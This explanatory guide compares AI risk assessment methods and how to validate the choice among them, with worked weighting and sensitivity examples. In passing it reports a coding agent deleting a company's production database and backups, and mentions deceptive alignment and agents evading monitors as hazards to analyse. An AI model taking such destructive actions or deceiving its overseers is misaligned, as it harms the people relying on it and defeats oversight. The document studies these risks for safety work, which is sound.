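# How to validate choices among competing AI risk assessment methods

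## What is being chosen, and what would show that the choice is sound?

An AI risk assessment method is a repeatable procedure for identifying, analysing or estimating the ways an AI system could cause harm. Engineers devised most of the established methods for other technologies, such as missile launch systems, chemical plants, nuclear reactors and aircraft. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard on risk assessment techniques (IEC, 2019) summarises a range of them and gives guidance on selecting among them. The methods differ in what an analyst has to know beforehand, how much work they take and what they produce, so an organisation that cannot run them all has to choose. Nobody has settled how to make that choice for AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found no consensus on which way of structuring a risk model suits which class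 of AI risk.

Suppose a software company is about to give an AI coding agent write access to its code and production database, and its safety team has the resources for only one risk assessment method. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, a platform for car rental businesses, in nine seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, reports a 30-hour outage. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* relays founder Jer Crane's account that the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and that it had access to the production environment. The safety team wants a method that finds this hazard, and ones not yet reported, before the agent goes live.

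### Six methods

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the system's components, notes how each could fail and what would follow, then rates each failure for severity, likelihood and detectability and ranks the failures by the product of these ratings. Some writers call the version with ratings FMECA, with a C for criticality. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for a language model. The component is the training process that aligns the model through human feedback, the failure is deceptive alignment, the cause is that training rewards outputs that trick the reviewers, and the chance of detection is extremely low.

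Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction, from one unwanted event back through AND and OR gates to its causes. Bell Laboratories developed it in 1961 for the Minuteman missile (Thomas, 2012, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*). The analysis identifies the smallest combinations of failures that would cause the event, and gives a probability if the failure rates are known. For the coding agent, one such combination might be "agent issues a delete command" AND "no usable backup survives". If the probability is 1 in 100 a year for the deletion and 1 in 50 for the missing backup, the probability of both is 1 in 5,000 a year, provided that the two are independent, as analysts typically assume. At PocketOS the same agent deleted both the data and the backups within seconds, so multiplying the two probabilities would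 have given a badly wrong estimate.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a structured team discussion. According to *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026), the team divides the system into connected nodes and looks for deviations from expected behaviour at each. Guide words prompt the discussion, and *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) gives "more", "less" and "reverse" as examples. At the node where the agent's commands reach the database, "more" suggests an agent that deletes more tables than the task called for. The team produces a list of deviations, their causes and their consequences.

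Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) sets out four steps: define the purpose (which losses to prevent), model the control structure (who commands what, and what feedback returns), identify the unsafe control actions, and write scenarios that explain how a loss could happen. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applied STPA to a coding agent inside a generic AI laboratory. One of the eight hazards it listed was a mismatch between the safeguards and the deployed model's actual capabilities or autonomy.

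The functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) does not require the analyst to assume that something fails. In *Assessing the reliability and validity of an FRAM model*, Grabbe, Arifagic and Bengler (2022) explain that the analyst describes the work as functions, each with an input, an output, a precondition, a resource, a control and a time, and then asks how much each function's output varies in timing and precision. The resulting map shows how the functions are coupled and how ordinary variation can add up to an accident through those couplings. For the agent, one such variation might be that reviewers spend a little less time on each change as the number of changes grows.

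Quantitative risk modelling splits a harm scenario into steps, estimates each numerically and combines the estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk by multiplying how often the chain of events starts, the probability that it runs to the end, and the size of the harm. If the agent does 1,000 tasks a year that touch production, one in 2,000 ends in a destroyed database, and a destroyed database costs 300,000 dollars, the expected loss is 150,000 dollars a year. Murray and colleagues ask experts for ranges instead of single numbers and run simulations over them. The result is a distribution that gives the probability that annual damage exceeds some amount.

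The methods produce different kinds of output: a ranked table of failures, a tree, a set of scenarios or a distribution of dollar losses. To compare how much each method found, someone has to translate these outputs into a common unit, usually the hazard. This takes judgement. "Agent deletes the database" could count as one hazard or as four, one for each way it might happen, and every later count depends on that decision.

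### Turning preferences into a ranking

The team can argue the choice out in words. Carlucci and colleagues did so: they wanted methods built for hazards that arise between components, and methods that complement one another, and they settled on STPA, FRAM and a relative of STPA suited to published safety frameworks. A team can also put numbers on its criteria. Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) ranks options by combining their scores on several criteria, and the simplest version is a weighted sum:

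$$V(a) = \sum_i w_i \, s_i(a)$$

Here $a$ is a method, $s_i(a)$ is its score on criterion $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight, the number that says how much the criterion counts. The weights usually add up to 1. With invented numbers and scores out of 10, three of the candidates might look like this:

| Method | Finds interaction hazards (weight 0.5) | Low cost (weight 0.3) | Numerical output (weight 0.2) | Total |
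|---|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 9 | 5 | 1 | 6.2 |
| Quantitative risk modelling | 5 | 3 | 9 | 5.2 |
| FMEA | 4 | 8 | 3 | 5.0 |

The weights come from people's priorities. An organiser may ask managers to divide 100 points among the criteria, to compare criteria two at a time, or to say how much it would be worth to move from the worst available score to the best on each one. The last question is useful because a weight is an exchange rate between criteria. In the table, one point on interaction hazards is worth two and a half points on numerical output. Good scores on one criterion can therefore make up for very poor scores on another. A method that found no interaction hazards but earned full marks for cost and numerical output would tie with FMEA at 5.0.

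Scores can come from measurement (such as the hours that past assessments took), published comparisons, or someone's opinion. Evidence can refute a score but not a weight, because a score of 9 for STPA on interaction hazards is a claim about STPA, while a weight of 0.5 reflects what the company cares about.

The total of 6.2 leaves three questions open. The first is whether the ranking is stable, meaning that STPA stays on top when the weights, the scores or the list of candidates change a little. The team can check this in a spreadsheet without assessing any AI systems. The second is whether the scores are accurate. If STPA's true score on interaction hazards is 6 and not 9, its total drops to 4.7 and it finishes last. The third, which should concern the team most, is whether the chosen method finds the harms that matter when the team's own analysts use it.

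Answering one of these questions well does little to answer the others. STPA might rank first under every plausible set of weights even if its score of 9 is based on reputation. Every score might be accurate even if the criteria, such as cost and familiarity, have no bearing on whether the method finds anything. Grabbe and colleagues, citing earlier work in human factors (the study of people at work in technical systems), note that practitioners often choose methods for their familiarity and ease of use rather than for evidence of reliability or validity.

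### Reliability and the kinds of validity

Reliability is the extent to which a method gives the same result when the same analyst repeats it later (intra-rater reliability) or when different analysts use it (inter-rater reliability). If two members of the safety team each run STPA on the coding agent and find largely different hazards, inter-rater reliability is low. Grabbe and colleagues adopt the rule from earlier human factors research that a method must be reliable to be valid, but that reliability alone does not make it valid. For example, a checklist whose only item is whether the agent passed its benchmark would be highly reliable but almost useless for assessing risk.

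Researchers disagree about how much unreliability should count against a method. Carlucci and colleagues concede that other analysts with the same sources would plausibly have drawn different control structures and found different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative safety methods, which make judgements open to audit but don't eliminate them. Grabbe and colleagues go further and consider repeat tests unsuitable for FRAM, especially for large models, because so much depends on who builds the model. They recommend that analysts combine documents, interviews, observation and simulation instead. These are fair descriptions of the methods, but they are less reassuring for a team with one budget and one analyst, because an audit trail records the judgements the analyst made and is a poor guide to hazards the analyst never considered. Pooling several analysts' work doesn't fully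 solve the problem. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), a study of methods for explaining accidents after the fact, warns that merging unreliable analyses adds false alarms as well as hits.

There are several kinds of validity, and writers do not use their names consistently. Face validity means that a method looks suitable to the people judging it. For example, a head of security approves an STPA diagram of the coding agent because it matches the company as they know it. Grabbe and colleagues report that most earlier attempts to validate FRAM models relied on interviews, workshops and similar discussions. Experts who know the work do spot misplaced boxes, but they may also approve of a diagram because it is detailed and resembles the last one.

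Content validity is the extent to which a method covers everything it is supposed to assess. An assessment of the coding agent has poor content validity if it tests the model at length but skips the access rules, the backup arrangements and the people who approve changes. Grabbe and colleagues treat content and face validity as the same thing, while *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* equates content validity with completeness. It is worth keeping content validity separate from face validity, because a method can look right to everyone involved and still leave out large parts of the system.

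For a risk method, construct validity concerns the method's underlying theory of how accidents happen. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) uses the loss of the Mars Polar Lander to criticise FMEA and fault trees on this point. The lander's legs produced false sensor signals as they deployed. Engineers expected this, but the software requirements did not mention it, and the software shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. No component had failed, so an analyst looking only for failed components would have found nothing to record. The same problem can arise with a coding agent wherever parts that each work as specified can still cause harm. An agent that uses permissions it really does have to delete things it should not seems close to that. Still, a sound theory shows only that a method could find such a hazard, and we have to observe analysts using the method to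 learn whether they do find it.

A method has criterion validity if its observed results agree with an outside standard. When the standard already exists, such as a list of hazards that an expert panel has drawn up for the same agent, researchers call this concurrent validity. Leveson and Thomas offer roughly this kind of evidence for STPA. They write that in all the comparisons made, STPA found every causal scenario that the older methods did and many more, and that in some cases where the analysts had not been told about a past accident, only STPA found its cause. The blind cases are more persuasive because they test the methods against a real accident rather than against other analysts' findings. But Leveson and Thomas advocate STPA, and the additional scenarios count in its favor only if they are real.

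Criterion validity is called predictive validity when the outside standard is later events. For the coding agent, the team would file its hazard list before launch, log what goes wrong over the following year, and compare the two. Grabbe and colleagues ran a laboratory version of this test for road traffic, using a 285-function FRAM model of overtaking on a rural road. They disturbed two of the functions in a driving simulator by making the car ahead brake abruptly and weave, or by making the oncoming cars speed up from 100 to 120 km/h. With forty drivers, they checked whether the disturbance spread to the functions that were coupled in the model and to no others. The model's predictive validity was limited, and it did not carry over to changed conditions without some adaptation. A team could copy the design with a coding agent in a sandbox, and more cheaply, since an agent will repeat a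 task hundreds of times. But the sandbox cannot reproduce the months of routine in which human reviewers grow careless, which is the sort of thing FRAM is meant to catch.

Not everyone thinks that every method needs this kind of proof. Grabbe and colleagues cite a distinction between analytic methods, which help people understand a system, and evaluative ones, which measure or predict something. Construct and content validity might be enough for analytic methods. That seems reasonable for a method meant to start a useful conversation, but a team that uses the resulting list to decide which safeguards to build is treating it as a prediction, even if the method is called analytic. Murray and colleagues point out that a forecast of a tenfold rise in damages is much easier to refute than a forecast that damages will rise "significantly". They also acknowledge that data on realised harms from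 AI are scarce, so for now even specific forecasts are hard to check.

### Four measures

Recall and precision together measure how well a method's hazard list matches a reference list. Recall is the share of the reference hazards that the method found, and precision is the share of the method's listed hazards that are in the reference. Say the analyst lists 40 hazards for the coding agent, the reference has 50, and 20 appear on both. Recall is then 20/50, or 0.4, and precision is 20/40, or 0.5.

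Neither recall nor precision is enough to judge a method on its own. If an analyst pads the list to 200 entries and so matches 40 of the 50 in the reference, recall doubles to 0.8 but precision falls to 0.2, and the team has to investigate 160 entries that match nothing in the reference. A claim that one method "finds more" therefore needs to include the method's precision.

Both numbers also depend on the panel's reference. An entry counted as a false alarm may be a real hazard that the panel overlooked, and such oversights will most lower the scores of new methods aimed at unfamiliar hazards. Neither number accounts for severity, so a hazard that wastes an afternoon counts as much as one that destroys a database. The 30 hazards missing from the first list could include the only one that would have closed the company.

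Agreement between analysts calls for a different measure, because people agree by luck. Let two analysts sort the same 100 hazards into "serious" and "minor" and agree on 80. That sounds high. But if each calls about 82% of the hazards minor, they would agree on about 70 just by sorting at random in those proportions. Cohen's kappa removes the luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.8 - 0.7}{1 - 0.7} \approx 0.33$$

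where $p_o$ is the agreement observed and $p_e$ the agreement that chance would give. The analysts achieved a third of the agreement that chance had left open. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what luck would produce.

The Matthews correlation coefficient measures how closely an analyst's hazard list matches a reference list, with one number between −1 and +1. It uses all four outcomes: true positives (TP, hazards on both lists), false positives (FP, on the analyst's list only), false negatives (FN, on the reference list only) and true negatives (TN, non-hazards the analyst left off).

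$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The coefficient is hard to apply here because it depends on the number of true negatives, meaning things that could not go wrong and that the analyst correctly left out. The first example has 20 true positives, 20 false positives and 30 false negatives. If the analyst had worked from a fixed menu of 100 candidate hazards, there would be 30 true negatives and the coefficient would be exactly 0, no better than chance. With a menu of 1,000, there would be 930 true negatives and the same list would score 0.42. An analyst who starts from a blank page has no menu, so the coefficient has no definite value.

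*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* fixed the options so that true negatives could be counted. In the study, 30 practitioners analysed a fatal collision between an Uber automated test vehicle and a pedestrian twice, four weeks apart. For one method, they received 37 contributory factors and assigned each to one of eight levels of the road transport system. A participant who picked the same level both times scored one hit and seven correct rejections. A team testing methods on a coding agent could do the same with a checklist that mixes real hazards with ones that do not apply. This would measure how well analysts sort a list that someone else wrote, but not whether they would have thought of the hazards themselves. When analysts write their own lists, recall and precision are the usable measures.

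## On what evidence are AI risk assessment methods chosen today?

People who publish their reasons for choosing an AI risk assessment method mostly rely on argument. They read about the methods, ask what each one assumes, and keep those whose assumptions seem to hold for AI. They have little practical experience to draw on. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that established hazard and risk analysis techniques have still seen comparatively limited use on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems.

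### Choosing by argument

In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) set out to write the first comprehensive review of these techniques for companies trying to build human-level AI. They started from the IEC standard and added techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, for a total of more than 100. They then cut the list using four rules. A technique had to work for harm to society as well as harm to the business, and it had to account for rare, extreme events. They dropped techniques for keeping people reliable at routine tasks, because they saw no routine task at an AI company that could cause a catastrophe if done badly. They also dropped many techniques devised for hardware reliability, because they expected hardware failures to matter much less.

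Koessler and Schuett kept ten techniques and labelled each "strongly recommended", "recommended" or "encouraged". They give much the same reason for excluding FMEA, HAZOP and fault trees, which is that a traditional hardware technique "may be too simplistic" for catastrophes that arise from many interacting events.

Koessler and Schuett recommended bow-tie analysis. A bow-tie diagram puts the unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, and the analyst marks the controls in between. They gave STPA the weaker label "encouraged". It takes a long time to learn and apply, and they considered its advantage over older methods "still contested", so they advised companies to start with a bow-tie and keep STPA for complex issues. But they also pointed out that the left half of a bow-tie is a fault tree, and that the diagram ignores interactions between causes.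 They had counted this weakness against the fault tree, but accepted it in the bow-tie because the bow-tie is simple and draws attention to controls. That trade-off is defensible, but it depends on how they weighted their criteria, and they never wrote the weights down.

Evidence about results played a small part, mainly because little existed. For the Delphi technique, in which experts give anonymous estimates and revise them after seeing one another's reasoning, Koessler and Schuett found one study of long-term accuracy. Its participants correctly predicted, for 14 of 18 scenarios about the mental health profession in the United States, whether the scenario would occur over 30 years. For cross-impact analysis, which asks experts how far one event would change the odds of another, Koessler and Schuett found no empirical studies. They did not try any of the techniques on an AI system.

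In their 2023 review, Koessler and Schuett wrote that companies should reconsider two of the excluded groups: human reliability techniques if employees started overseeing a dangerous AI system, and hardware techniques if one AI system started keeping another in check. The coding-agent scenario that Carlucci and colleagues compiled from public documents in 2026 comes close to meeting both conditions, since people review the agent's code before it is merged and automated monitors flag suspicious sessions. Anyone who still cites the 2023 review as a reason to leave out FMEA should check whether that reason still applies.

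Carlucci and colleagues do cite it. They were looking for methods to analyse loss of control, and they rejected the older ones by naming an assumption that fails in each case:

- Fault trees, bow-ties and event trees (which follow the consequences of one event forward) look for failed parts and need an identifiable trigger, which a gradual loss of control may not have.
- HAZOP assumes process steps with a clear intended behaviour, and makes no allowance for an adversary.
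- FMEA takes components one at a time, so it is weaker on risks that come from how they interact.
- Quantitative risk modelling needs a way to split loss of control into steps, a record of past catastrophes and good tests of what models are inclined to do. The first does not exist, the record is empty, and the tests are immature.

That left STPA, FRAM and systems-theoretic early concept analysis (STECA), which examines a written description of a planned system for missing responsibilities and feedback.

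This reasoning is clearer than what most organisations write down, and it can be checked, but its citations are weak. Carlucci and colleagues cite Koessler and Schuett for all the qualitative exclusions, including the bow-tie, even though Koessler and Schuett ranked the bow-tie above STPA. When Koessler and Schuett argue that hardware techniques may not suit complex AI systems, one of their two sources is Leveson and Thomas's handbook on STPA. A reader of both papers might therefore count two independent verdicts against FMEA, when both rely in part on the work of people who promote STPA, its rival.

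Carlucci and colleagues also judged the methods' assumptions unevenly. They counted it against HAZOP that it does not address adversaries. But FRAM is based on the assumption that people and machines are doing their best, so it would not cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors. FRAM also treats technology as behaving much the same way each time, which is false for AI agents, and they had to override that assumption before they could use the method. They acknowledge both problems, and adapting a method is reasonable. But they did not try adapting HAZOP, which might also have worked, for example with a guide word for deliberate evasion.

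They conclude that their three methods produced findings that an analysis of the model alone would have missed. They did not run FMEA, HAZOP or a bow-tie analysis on the same coding agent, so the result cannot show that these rejected methods would have missed anything. Even if they had run them, the outcome would be hard to interpret, because they expect results to vary between analysts, and any differences in the findings might come from the analysts rather than the methods.

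A team that would rather defer to an authoritative source can consult the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), but it does not match methods to organisations. It lists bow-ties, the Delphi method, probabilistic risk assessment and STPA in one alphabetical table, with the caveat that not every method will suit every AI developer or deployer. Bengio and colleagues also found that evidence on how well AI risk management practices work in the real world "remains limited", partly because so few incidents are reported. They aimed to describe current practice and avoided making recommendations, so a method's appearance in the table is not a sign that it works.

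### Two scoring exercises from outside AI

Scores can rest on the same kind of reading as arguments, though they look more rigorous. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (Shefa and Topcu, 2025) compares FMEA with two other techniques for engineered systems in general. Functional hazard analysis (FHA) identifies what would happen if each of the system's functions went wrong, and functional failure identification and propagation (FFIP) simulates how a fault spreads from one function to the next. Shefa and Topcu reviewed the literature and checked each technique against eight capabilities, but they did not use the techniques to analyse any system.

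Shefa and Topcu credit FFIP with four capabilities: identifying emergent behaviour, tracing how faults spread, handling several failures at once, and modelling how components behave once they are faulty. They credit FMEA and FHA with three each: rating likelihood, rating severity, and ranking risks formally. The remaining row is a drawback, dependence on the analyst's subjective judgement, which they assign to FMEA and FHA. A simple count of marks would therefore show all three methods tied at four, because it would count the drawback as a capability.

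The rows also overlap considerably. FFIP's four strengths all concern how failures behave and combine, and the three strengths of FMEA and FHA all concern rating risks, so the eight rows come close to being just two criteria. FMEA and FHA have identical marks, so the table can't help anyone choose between them. The row on subjectivity is less certain than a tick suggests, because the designer using FFIP also has to judge what states each function can be in. Shefa and Topcu support the claim that FMEA results vary widely with experts' beliefs by citing a 2007 work that sets out FFIP. Their conclusion may still be right, since FFIP simulates interactions and may well be better at following them. But the ticks record what each technique is meant to do, and an engineer would have to run all three on one system to learn how well they do it.

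A 2026 study from the process industries, *Development of a Comparative Framework for identifying the Optimal Process Safety Management*, used more elaborate arithmetic. It compared four safety management systems, which are whole programmes for preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases, so it is further removed from choosing a risk assessment method. The researchers used the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which derives weights by comparing criteria two at a time, and then PROMETHEE-II, which ranks options by comparing them with one another on each criterion. The same five process safety experts supplied both the weights and the evaluations. The Integrated Process Safety Management System ranked first, and the researchers called it "the most reliable".

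The researchers base this claim on the system having the most comprehensive coverage of critical safety elements, as judged by five experts. That is evidence of content validity. A plant manager could easily take the claim to mean that the system leads to fewer explosions, but the study's abstract mentions no accident data. Supporting that interpretation would require comparing accident rates at plants that use the four systems, allowing for differences in what the plants make and how old they are. The researchers say they recruited experts "to ensure practical validity", but expert approval is closer to face validity.

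### When several groups rate the same companies

With only one set of scores, nobody can tell how much another scorer would have differed. Several groups have rated the same AI companies, so their ratings give better evidence of how much scorers differ. These ratings grade companies' safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they will manage catastrophic risks, or companies' safety practices more broadly, rather than risk assessment methods. But the work is similar, because in both cases a few people read documents and mark them against a list of criteria.

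*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria. One researcher scored three of the four parts, another scored the fourth, and two more reviewed everything. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Zach Stein-Perlman describes collecting actions that companies could take to improve safety and then evaluating some of the companies on them, so one person both chose the criteria and gave the scores. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) relied on a panel of AI academics and governance experts. According to Fortune (2025), the panel used public material and survey answers from five of the eight companies.

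| Rating | What the raters graded | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | Written safety frameworks | 21% | 20% |
| AI Lab Watch, as reported by Stelling and colleagues | Actions to improve safety | 5% | 20% |
| Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Safety practices in several areas | 1.10 (D) | 2.08 (C) |

Google DeepMind's two scores of 20% are shares of different totals, so they do not show agreement. The relevant comparison is the order of the two companies. Meta is narrowly ahead of Google DeepMind in the first rating and far behind in the other two. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth, still behind Google DeepMind, which stayed in the top three.

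Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each group measured. Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on risk modelling and on monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's uses more discretionary wording. The other ratings also count work such as published safety research. This explanation is plausible and probably accounts for most of the gap between 5% and 21%. But the totals alone are not enough to determine how much of the gap comes from different criteria and how much from different judgement. To find out, two groups would have to score the same companies independently on the same criteria. Stelling and colleagues instead revised their scores until few disagreements remained, which makes the marks more consistent but leaves no measure of how far the scorers differed at the start. They concede that the line between marks of 25% and 50% is not always sharp.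 If all 65 criteria counted equally, raising three marks from 25% to 50% would add just over one percentage point to a company's total, about as much as Meta's lead.

Stelling and colleagues did the scoring at SaferAI, a non-profit that helped write the framework of G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi. G42 came third with 24%, ahead of both Meta and Google DeepMind. The researchers disclose this connection and publish their reasoning for all 780 marks so that others can check it. G42 could have scored well without any bias, since a company tends to meet the criteria its advisers think in terms of. Similarly, when an STPA specialist draws up the criteria for choosing a method, STPA can be more likely to meet them.

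Raters also have to choose between questions they can answer consistently and questions that matter more. Stelling and colleagues check whether a commitment is present and state that they do not assess its quality. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes seven criteria graded from A to F, the first of which is how likely the framework is to keep risks acceptable if the company follows it. This is much closer to what a regulator wants to know, but it is also much harder to grade. Alaga and colleagues admit that scores may be inconsistent and that graders may struggle to tell the six grades apart. They also leave the criteria unweighted, though they doubt that all seven are equally important. People comparing risk assessment methods have the same problem, because they can easily agree that FMEA produces a ranked list but will find it much harder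 to agree on whether the list will include a hazard that later causes harm.

### What argument can settle

Reasoned selection is still useful because theory can sometimes settle the choice. Koessler and Schuett excluded value at risk, a banking technique that estimates how much an investor could lose under normal market conditions, because it covers only financial losses and neglects rare extremes. These limits are enough to show, without a trial, that it is unsuitable for assessing a catastrophe.

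Often there are also no outcomes to test the methods against. If a harm has never happened, no method has a record of predicting it, and a company that has to decide this month cannot wait for that record. It may then be more honest to explain the choice in a paragraph than to score the methods. Carlucci and colleagues refused to assign severity and likelihood figures to their hazards because, without operating data, the figures would give a false impression of precision. The same objection applies to giving STPA a 9 out of 10 when nobody has measured what it finds.

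But a failed assumption may invalidate only one use of a method. Wrongly assuming independence invalidates a fault tree's probability for PocketOS, but the tree would still have been useful because it shows the deletion of the data and the loss of the backups side by side, which prompts the question of whether a single agent could cause both.

An argument that holds for one risk can also fail for another. Carlucci and colleagues rejected quantitative modelling for loss of control, but noted that others have applied it to cyberattacks, where analysts have a standard breakdown of attack steps and decades of data on threats. The software company from the previous section worries about an agent destroying a database. That has happened before, its steps are fairly easy to list, and the company can estimate what an outage would cost. If its safety team copied the choice of STPA, STECA and FRAM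 without rereading the reasons, it would reject quantitative modelling on grounds that mostly don't apply to the company's risk.

Argument is least useful for ranking the methods it has not ruled out. Koessler and Schuett agree with Carlucci and colleagues that a bow-tie diagram leaves out interactions, but the two groups reach opposite conclusions about using one. They disagree about how much those omissions matter in practice compared with the time that a simple diagram saves. Resolving this disagreement requires counting the real hazards that teams miss when they use the diagram.

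## How much does a ranking depend on the weights and scores?

In a close ranking, a small change in one weight or one score can put a different method first. In this section's invented example, a software team rates three methods from 1 to 5 on how well they find interaction hazards, how repeatable their results are and how little effort they take. The team gives half the weight to interaction hazards and a quarter to each of the other criteria.

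| Method (invented scores) | Interaction hazards (0.5) | Repeatability (0.25) | Low effort (0.25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3.5 |
| FMEA | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.0 |
| Quantitative risk modelling | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |

### Switching points

STPA leads because of its score on interaction hazards, so the team will want to know how far that weight can fall before FMEA overtakes it. Call the weight $w$. The other two criteria share the remaining $1-w$ equally. FMEA scores 4 on both of them and STPA scores 2 on both, which gives

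$$\text{FMEA} = 2w + 4(1-w) = 4 - 2w, \qquad \text{STPA} = 5w + 2(1-w) = 2 + 3w$$

STPA is ahead when $2 + 3w > 4 - 2w$, or when $w$ exceeds 0.4. In this example, this threshold holds even if repeatability and effort get unequal weights, because each method scores the same on repeatability as on effort. The team chose 0.5, which is 0.1 above the threshold. If one manager would have chosen 0.5 and another 0.35, they may not realize that their weights favor different methods.

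The scores have switching points too. Lowering STPA's score on interaction hazards from 5 to 4 takes half a point off its total and produces a tie at 3.0. Raising FMEA's score on the same criterion from 2 to 3 also produces a tie. A one-point change to any of the other seven scores leaves STPA in front. If the team has a day to check its scores, the two for interaction hazards are the most worth checking.

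### Every set of weights at once

Managers often cannot agree on weights or will not state them. For such cases, Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998), in *SMAA*, proposed stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis, which looks for the weights that would rank each option first. In practice, a computer draws thousands of sets of weights at random, ranks the options under each set and counts how often each option comes first. *SMAA-2* (Lahdelma and Salminen, 2001) extended the count to every rank. The share of draws in which an option takes a given rank is its rank acceptability index for that rank.

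With three criteria, you can do the calculation by hand. All the sets of weights that add up to 1 form a triangle, and each corner gives all the weight to one criterion. STPA ranks first wherever the weight on interaction hazards exceeds 0.4. That region is a smaller triangle of the same shape in the interaction hazards corner. Its sides are $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$ times as long, so its area is $(1-0.4)^2 = 0.36$ of the whole. If every set of weights is equally likely, STPA ranks first in 36% of cases and FMEA in the other 64%.

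Quantitative modelling never comes first, whatever the weights, even though no rival beats it on every criterion. It scores higher than FMEA on interaction hazards and higher than STPA on repeatability. But FMEA and STPA average 3.5, 3 and 3 on the three criteria, while quantitative modelling scores 3, 3 and 1. Its total therefore can't exceed the average of the FMEA and STPA totals, and at least one of those two totals must equal or exceed their average.

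| Method (invented scores) | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | 64% | 23.5% | 12.5% |
| STPA | 36% | 47.3% | 16.7% |
| Quantitative risk modelling | 0% | 29.2% | 70.8% |

The 64% is the share of possible weights under which FMEA ranks higher, not the probability that FMEA is the better method. It depends on treating all possible weights as equally likely. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco, 2023) points out that analysts generally make this assumption and that it need not be true.

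A little agreement about priorities can be more useful than a large simulation that ignores them. In the example, suppose the managers agree only that interaction hazards deserve more weight than either of the other criteria. If the analyst draws only from weights that fit this, STPA comes first in 96% of cases. If the managers also put repeatability ahead of effort, they have a full order of the criteria, which several formulas can turn into weights. Lakmayer and Danielson (2025) tested the robustness of these formulas in *Efficient Weight Ranking in Multi-Criteria Decision Support Systems*. The rank sum formula gives interaction hazards a weight of 0.50, rank reciprocal gives 0.55 and rank order centroid gives 0.61. All three weights are above 0.4, so the team would not need to settle which formula is best.

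The analysis also produces a central weight vector for each method, which is the average of all the weights that rank it first. For STPA it is 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and for FMEA about 0.18, 0.41 and 0.41. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (Pelegrina and Pelissari, 2026) recommends showing these vectors to decision-makers, who can then see which priorities would justify each choice. A manager who can't assign weights may still recognise which of the two sets is closer to the company's priorities.

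The confidence factor shows the effect of uncertain scores. It is the probability that a method comes first under its own central weights. Suppose STPA's score on interaction hazards is equally likely to be 3, 4 or 5. Under its central weights, STPA beats FMEA with a 4 or a 5 but loses with a 3, so its confidence factor is two thirds. That is low, given that these weights are typical of people who would favour STPA. A score of 4 also lowers STPA's acceptability index, because the switching weight rises to 0.5 and STPA's share of first places drops from 36% to 25%.

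### What a weight has to measure

The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British civil servants, recommends setting weights by swing weighting, in which people judge how much the step from the worst level to the best matters on each criterion. It rejects the most common method, asking how important each criterion is, as invalid. People give a criterion like safety a high weight because of its name, even when the options barely differ on it.

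In the invented example, the organiser would ask the managers to imagine a method with the worst available score on everything: 2 on interaction hazards, 2 on repeatability and 1 on effort. The organiser would then ask which score they would raise to the best available first. Suppose they choose to raise interaction hazards from 2 to 5. That swing gets 100 points. They then judge that raising repeatability from 2 to 4 is worth half as much, and so is raising effort from 1 to 4, so those swings get 50 points each. Dividing each swing's points by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

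These weights belong to scales that run from 0 for the worst candidate to 100 for the best. On those scales STPA scores 100, 0 and 33, and FMEA scores 0, 100 and 100. STPA still wins, by 58 to 50, but the switching point moves from 0.40 to 0.45. A weight of 0.42 therefore selects STPA on the original scale and FMEA on the new one, so a weight is incomplete without the scale it belongs to. (The ends of these scales also move when the list of candidates changes, which causes trouble of its own.)

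British guidance on public spending, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, makes the same point using the choice of a family car. Safety matters, but it deserves little weight if all the cars on offer are about equally safe. In the guidance's worked example, raising the weight on the second criterion from 50% to 60%, and lowering two others, moves Option C ahead of Option A by 83 points to 82.5. The guidance attributes this swap to the weights, but it also depends on an unexplained change in C's score on the first criterion, which is 40 in the table of agreed scores and 80 in the tables that follow. With the original 40, C would get 75 points and A would stay first under both sets of weights.

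### Overlapping criteria and uneven steps

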